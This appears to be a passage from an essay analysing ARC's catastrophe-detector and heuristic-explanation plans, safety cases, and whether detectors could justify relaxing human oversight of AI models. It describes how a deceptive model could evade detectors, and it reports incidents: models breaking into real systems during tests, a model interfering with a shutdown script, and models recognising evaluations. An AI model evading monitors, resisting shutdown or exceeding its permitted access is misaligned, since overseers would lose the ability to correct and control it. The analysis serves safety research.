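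The catastrophe detector may also exclude a great deal of harm by design. ARC defines a catastrophe as behaviour that must never occur, such as destroying all life on Earth. It classes a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian as undesirable but not catastrophic. Developers would need to specify lesser harms separately to estimate them.

ARC's default plan for a catastrophe detector is to have a weaker, trusted AI examine each action that a stronger model proposes. The weaker AI would have more time, could question the stronger model, and could run experiments. It would not need to be very good, because a sensitive enough estimate could distinguish a deceptive model from a benign one if the weaker AI had even a tiny chance of recognising each catastrophe. But there might be catastrophes that it has *no* chance of recognising. If a deceptive model knew which ones they were and caused only those,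 even a perfectly accurate estimate would make it look safe. In 2024, ARC did not know how to build a detector that avoided this problem, and had not made it a priority because it thought it was more likely to fail at the estimation itself.

The choice of test inputs can also hide a danger completely. *Where did D go?*, a critique of ARC's plan, describes sensors that report three significant figures in tests and four in use. If a model misbehaved only when it received a fourth figure, the correct estimate of its probability of misbehaving on the test inputs would be zero. ARC's training scheme includes an adversary that searches for dangerous input distributions, but the critique points out that the matching sampling principle, which fixes the distribution in advance, has no such adversary. The critique also acknowledges that a good explanation might reveal a dangerous mechanism, which developers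 could then remove without finding the input that triggers it.

ARC acknowledges that a model may predict an input its developers can't produce. It hopes to understand the inputs "as well as the AI system" does, so that the estimate includes anything the model predicts it will encounter. Matolcsi shows the limits of this standard with an example. Suppose a model behaves catastrophically only when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and each property appears in 2 of 10,000 sampled prompts. All three will occur together in about 8 of every trillion prompts if the properties are independent, but in 2 of every 10,000, or 25 million times as often, if they always occur together.

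How often a model's misbehaviour will be triggered depends on what people write, and the model may not have learned this. ARC replies that developers don't need to know more than the model does. Matolcsi calls this reasonable, but he doubts that it leaves much hope of predicting accidental misbehaviour, because the model usually has no estimate of how often it will be triggered. A scheming model does have some estimate of how likely its chosen signal is to appear, but he thinks that extracting this estimate is more or less the original problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

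Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain that very small estimates need special care because a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Suppose ARC's method gave a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe, but there was a 1% chance of a serious flaw in the catastrophe detector, the input distribution or the explanation. If the chance of catastrophe given such a flaw was one in 10,000, the overall probability would be about one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure.

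### Alignment as a relation

A reader who replied to Christiano in 2026 argued that even a complete explanation of a model would leave out what matters most. The reader saw alignment as a relation between a model, the people it serves, what they meant and the circumstances, so it can't be determined by examining the model alone. The reader compared this to judging whether an employee acted as a manager intended, which requires knowing the purpose of the request, whether the manager was mistaken, whom the action affected, and whether the employee could have asked for clarification. An explanation might cover every computation in the model, but people would still have to decide which differences between computations were important.

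Suppose two offices run identical copies of a model, and each tells its copy to delete last year's emails. The deletion is routine in one office, but a court has ordered the other to keep its emails, and nobody has told the model. Both copies receive the same input and perform the same computation, so an algorithm that examines only the model and its input must return the same result for both, even though only one deletion is illegal.

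ARC could give two answers. Its goal is intent alignment, which it describes as training models to be helpful and honest rather than to try to manipulate or deceive people. This is narrower than making every outcome good. By that standard both copies are aligned, and the second office's problem is a lack of information. If a copy had worked out that there was a court order and concealed it, its computation would have been different, and an explanation could in principle reveal the difference.

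ARC plans to base its estimates on a catastrophe detector and an input distribution as well as the model's weights. People can use the detector and the distribution to bring in their own standards and circumstances. For example, the detector could check whether the company was allowed to delete the emails. Christiano's question about what an investigation of an incident would find also lets people bring in these standards and circumstances.

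With these answers, people still have to supply the standard, and ARC has done little work on that. Winer calls what to align a model to the most neglected part of ARC's agenda. He favours an AI that helps its users stay safe and learn about the world, and leaves hard questions to their future selves. Such an AI would have to make the world better, as its users would eventually judge it, without manipulating their judgement. Winer considers this a real technical problem and doesn't expect ARC to be able to test solutions for years.

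The reader who raised the objection accepted that explanations could provide strong assurance about more limited questions, such as whether a system concealed information or took an irreversible step without asking for confirmation. A rule requiring confirmation before any permanent deletion would have given both offices a chance to stop. An algorithm could check that the model followed this rule without any information about the court order.

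## Whether these methods could justify relaxing human oversight

Human oversight takes time, because people have to read logs, carry out audits and approve actions such as permanent deletions. As models take on more work, their developers and users will want to do less of this. Anomaly detection and heuristic explanations might give them a reason to, but some kinds of oversight are much safer to give up than others.

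### Four things people could give up

Suppose an electricity company uses an AI model to run its grid. Engineers review some of the model's decisions the next morning and audit the whole system once a year. The model needs their approval for any action that would cut power to a large area, and they can switch it off or have its developer retrain it.

| What the engineers give up | How easily they can undo this | What evidence they need first |
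|---|---|---|
| Reading as many decisions | Within a day, if the company still keeps the logs | How many harmful decisions the detector misses, compared with reading at random |
| Approving large actions in advance | They can restore the rule at once, but they can't undo every action taken in the meantime | A low enough limit on how often the model takes harmful actions that nobody can undo, from a check that finishes before the action takes effect |
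| The yearly audit | Over months or years, because auditors lose their skills and the company may stop keeping the right records | Evidence from another source that the detector still works after the model and its inputs have changed |
| The power to halt or retrain the model | Perhaps never, because the model or whoever controls it could refuse | Very strong evidence that the model won't need correcting, even in situations nobody has foreseen |

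The power to halt the model makes the other three changes safer to try. If the engineers let the model take large actions without approval too soon, they can still switch it off when they discover the mistake. The audit offers similar protection because it can reveal a broken detector. A broken detector can raise no alarms, just like a working one that has nothing to find, so engineers who cancel the audit because there are no alarms may never learn whether the detector works.

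Even a mediocre detector could justify reading fewer decisions. Suppose the model makes 10,000 decisions a day, 10 of them harmful, and the engineers read 1,000 at random, finding one harmful decision on average. Now suppose a grid detector did as well as Feng and colleagues' best combination, which caught about 45% of harmful cases at a false alarm rate of 1%. It would flag about 104 decisions a day, including four or five of the harmful ones. If the engineers read only those 104, they would do about a tenth of the work and find more than four times as many harmful decisions.

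They could then read another 100 unflagged decisions a day, chosen at random. If they can recognise a harmful decision when they read it, they would find one that the detector missed about every 18 days, and after a year they would have a rough idea of how much it misses.

The same detector would be a poor reason to stop requiring human approval for large actions. It would still miss five or six harmful decisions a day, and if any of them could black out a city, a person should review it before it takes effect.

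### The argument for trusting a quiet detector

A developer who wanted to stop checking unflagged outputs altogether could argue as follows:

1. The trusted set is sound, so the model's behaviour on it came about for acceptable reasons.
2. The explanation is adequate, so it accounts for how the model produces that behaviour.
3. The detector flags every output that comes about in some other way.
4. People act on each flag in time to prevent serious damage.
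5. The harms that raise no flag are rare or small enough to tolerate.
6. Therefore, people can stop checking outputs that the detector doesn't flag.

The conclusion follows if all five premises are true. But if each independently had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only 59%.

The fourth premise also requires that people can still block an action, switch the model off or retrain it, because acting on a flag means doing one of these things. The argument therefore can't show that people no longer need these abilities.

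The premise that the model behaves as intended on the trusted set has good support only where people can check every case, or where researchers installed the behaviour themselves, as in the Alice and Bob experiments. It has little support for long tasks that agents carry out alone, since many apparent successes on such tasks involve cheating.

Nobody has adequately explained any model that a company would want to rely on. In ARC's AlgZoo collection, the largest network that ARC's researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 weights.

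A partial explanation can also pass sensible tests and still be wrong. Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gave an example in a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin. Researchers had edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Asked how to get to the tower, the model gave train directions to Rome, as if the new fact had replaced the old one. But the model also answered "Rome" when asked where Barack Obama was born, if the question began with a remark about the Eiffel Tower. The edit may have left the old fact in place and added a new one strong enough to override it.

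Nanda thinks the same problem affects attempts to make models forget dangerous knowledge. Usually the knowledge is still there, and someone with full control of the model can easily undo whatever suppresses it. A company that released such a model because it believed the knowledge was gone would be relying on a false explanation.

The evidence that these methods reliably flag anomalies is poor. The best activation detectors were nearly perfect on arithmetic but no better than chance on some other tasks, and in theory a model could hide a mechanism from every efficient detector.

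Developers can search huge numbers of records and may still find problems too late. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts the scan had missed.

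Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, which left 9.2 million for Claude to examine more closely. Claude found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

Anthropic searched old records for a known kind of problem, so the search didn't test live anomaly detection. But it shows how hard the fourth premise is to satisfy. The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months. Reading 9.2 million transcripts at five minutes each would take one person about 380 years of full-time work. Anthropic used a model to read them, so its confidence in the result depends partly on trusting that model.

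People have to decide which harms that still get through are tolerable, and those who bear the harm may disagree with those who save time by checking less. The kind of harm matters as well as how often it occurs, because some harms arise through a model's usual mechanism, and even a perfect anomaly detector would not flag them.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a security test in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given it internet access, and the safeguards Anthropic puts on its generally released models were off, so the rate in ordinary use could be very different. Still, these incidents are a reason not to assume that everything short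 of a catastrophe is tolerable.

### Redirecting attention and keeping power

Christiano's original proposal doesn't require people to give up any power over a model. Under ARC's 2022 plan, people respond to a flag by shutting the model down and retraining it. This is a much stronger case for redirecting human attention than for removing human control.

Nanda's interview gives an example of people investigating a suspicious case. A model had interfered with a script meant to shut it down, which looked like an attempt at self-preservation. His team read the model's written reasoning and found that it was trying to finish some maths problems and treated shutting down as a breach of its instructions. When the researchers told it that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing, the interference stopped completely. The team didn't need advanced tools, but someone had to look at the case,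 and the model's reasoning had to be readable. Nanda considers this readability very useful but fragile.

Christiano acknowledges that shutting down and retraining a model won't always be enough. If the grid model balances supply and demand every second and no other system can take over, switching it off could cause a catastrophe by cutting power to every hospital in the region. The engineers would have the legal right and the physical means to halt the model, but they couldn't do so safely.

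Relaxing oversight can cause this situation. A company that no longer needs engineers to approve the model's actions may dismiss or reassign them. After a few years, nobody remembers how to run the grid by hand, so halting the model has become too dangerous, even though no one decided to give up that power. Before cutting back on approvals, the company would therefore need a backup that works without the model, and it would have to keep practising the switch.

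Retraining also fails if nobody can judge the flagged case. Suppose the model proposes to rewire the grid in a way that no engineer understands, and the detector flags the plan. The engineers can refuse it, but they can't use it to retrain the model because they don't know whether the plan was good or bad. If they refuse every such plan, they may lose much of the benefit of a model that is better at the job than they are. If they approve the plans anyway, the flags achieve nothing. Christiano says both situations would require some other mechanism.

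A developer might also hesitate to halt a model because of competitors. In his interview with Patel, Christiano worries that if a company built a very powerful AI and delayed its release for safety reasons, someone could steal the model or the techniques behind it. The delay would then not remove the danger. He thinks developers should pause further progress on their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets.

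A developer can also keep the power to stop without committing to use it. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes a dispute between Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company. Calvin objected that Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it couldn't provide enough assurance about risk, and Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Anthropic can still stop, but a detector's flag would be less likely to lead to a shutdown if the company hasn't decided beforehand what would make it stop.

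### What judgements of low risk rest on today

Developers already publish arguments that their models are safe enough to use. Engineers call such an argument a safety case if it is structured, backed by evidence, and specific to one system and use. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was an early attempt at something similar for the models Anthropic had released by the summer of 2025. It concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk of the models acting on their own in ways that would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe.

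Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its argument about misalignment on eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning they probably couldn't do much harm without someone noticing. Later claims are that known misalignment would do little harm, that severe and pervasive unknown misalignment is very unlikely, and that Anthropic's safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe in most of the remaining cases. The report calls successful prevention only "somewhat likely" for unknown misalignment that affects everything a model does.

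Anthropic bases its claim that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely on four kinds of evidence: experience with earlier models, experience with deliberately adversarial training processes, how it trained these particular models, and the results of its alignment tests. Each alone supports at most the conclusion that such misalignment is "unlikely", and two support only "somewhat unlikely". Together they justify a stronger conclusion only if they don't share a weakness. For example, if a model can tell when it is being tested, its test results would be misleading, and the good record of earlier models might be misleading for the same reason. Anthropic lists greater awareness of testing among the limitations of its argument.

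METR (2026) had raised this problem in March, in its review of Anthropic's earlier report on sabotage. METR disagreed mainly about how sensitive the alignment tests were, because models that recognised the tests might have weakened the results.

In October, METR published its review of the August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of what was needed to rule out misalignment with confidence, and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its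 monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but METR says Anthropic made no redactions and the process changed none of the conclusions. Because Anthropic had this power and an interest in a favourable review, the criticisms are probably more informative than the agreement.

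A judgement that depends on limited capabilities can quickly go out of date. METR's November 2026 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* drew on much more non-public information and covered the risk from AI that speeds up AI research. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold by then.

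A good explanation of a model would be most valuable once the model can cause a catastrophe and recognise tests, because neither its limitations nor its good behaviour in tests is then reassuring. An explanation wouldn't depend on how the model behaves when it is being observed. But there appears to be no official guidance on how much weight a safety case may give to evidence from a model's internals. Without it, each developer decides how much its own detectors should count, and outside reviewers have no agreed standard for challenging that decision.

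### Whether any one method could be enough

ARC has the most ambitious hopes for such evidence. Christiano is convinced that success would greatly reduce the risk of an AI takeover, although he gives ARC only about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. An explanation of why a model tells the truth in training could show, for example, that it does so only while it believes it is in training. Developers would then know before release how the model was likely to behave. ARC wants them to use this knowledge to train the model differently, which again requires that people be able to retrain it.

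Nanda once hoped that researchers could fully reverse-engineer a model, but he no longer expects this. He told Wiblin that people shouldn't expect interpretability, or any other field of safety research, to make them confident that a model isn't deceptive. He would still find a moderately reliable way of detecting deception "incredibly helpful" and wants to use it as one of several methods. Wiblin compares this to layers of Swiss cheese, where something that slips through a hole in one layer may get stuck in the next. He suggests that picking up 90% of the concepts a model is using 90% of the time should be enough if other methods fill the gaps, but he also points out that deception could be in the part that nobody understands.

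Google DeepMind's interpretability team considers interpretability good at producing qualitative insights but weak on completeness and precision, so it looks for uses that don't need a high-confidence explanation. These include using a low-compute probe on a model's activations to select which outputs a more compute-intensive monitor should examine, and investigating outputs that a monitor has already flagged, to reduce false alarms. The team also works on suppressing a model's awareness that it is being tested, so that the test results are more informative.

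Another use is to find out whether a model that did something harmful was scheming or just confused. This requires evidence about a single event. Showing that a model is safe to leave alone requires evidence that it never schemes, which is much harder to get. Most of the team's chosen uses therefore make oversight more effective without giving a reason to reduce it.

In Patel's summary of Christiano's view in November 2026, no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. Christiano, who had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen, also doubted that risk assessment and governance were mature enough for people to notice when things started to go wrong. He put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year closer to 10% than to 1%.

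Christiano and Nanda differ more on how much a combination of methods would help. Suppose there are four methods, each with a 40% chance of working on a superhuman model. If they succeed or fail independently, there is an 87% chance that at least one works. If they all succeed or fail together, the chance is still 40%. Christiano thinks monitoring and control methods are likely to break down together, once people can no longer recognise malicious behaviour. Nanda's approach is strongest if methods that use a model's internals fail for different reasons from behavioural tests, and the DeepMind team values these methods for the same reason. There is some reason to think they do, since a model can behave well in a test without changing how its internals represent the situation. But a detector that needs people to judge its flags could also fail once people can't recognise malicious behaviour.

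### Anthropic's reason for keeping oversight

Anthropic trains its general-access models to put human oversight ahead of their other values for now. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is because training is still imperfect. A model could end up with mistaken beliefs or flawed values without knowing it, and people can't yet verify whether an AI's values and abilities are good enough to trust it with a particular power. Until they can, the company wants the model not to undermine people's attempts to stop or correct it, even when it is confident it is right. The model may still object openly or refuse to take part in something it finds abhorrent.

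The argument compares four cases.

| | The model accepts correction | The model resists correction |
|---|---|---|
| Its values are good | People lose a little of the good it could have done | Things may go well, but only by luck |
| Its values are bad | People can avert the disaster | The result could be a catastrophe |

Having a model accept human correction does little harm if its values are good and could prevent a catastrophe if they are bad, so it is the better choice as long as nobody knows which is the case. A reliable explanation of the model could change this by showing whether its values are good.

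One weakness is that a model's good values and its acceptance of correction come from the same training. If training fails to produce the first, it may also fail to produce the second. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that a model may turn out less trustworthy than they intend. People therefore have reason to keep ways of stopping a model that don't depend on its cooperation.

The constitution treats these limits as temporary. It expects them to loosen as alignment and interpretability research matures, and expects models to get more autonomy step by step as people have more reason to trust them. How good the evidence has to be for each step depends on what the oversight costs and what it might prevent. If *p* is the chance that the model has a serious fault, *L* is the harm that a kind of oversight would then prevent, and *c* is the cost of that oversight, it is worth keeping as long as

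*pL* > *c*.

Suppose human review of the grid model's routine decisions costs $50 million a year and would prevent $500 million of harm if the model had a fault. The review is worthwhile only if the chance of a fault is above 10%, so a detector that credibly lowered the estimated chance from 20% to 5% would justify stopping most of it. An off switch and a trained backup crew might cost $1 million a year and prevent a $100 billion disaster if the model had a fault. They are worth keeping unless the chance of a fault is below 1 in 100,000, so the same detector would not justify removing them.

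An explanation might one day support an estimate as low as the 1 in 100,000 needed to justify giving up the switch. But with even a 1% chance that the explanation was badly wrong, and a 5% chance of a fault in that case, the overall chance of a fault would be at least 1 in 2,000, which is 50 times too high.
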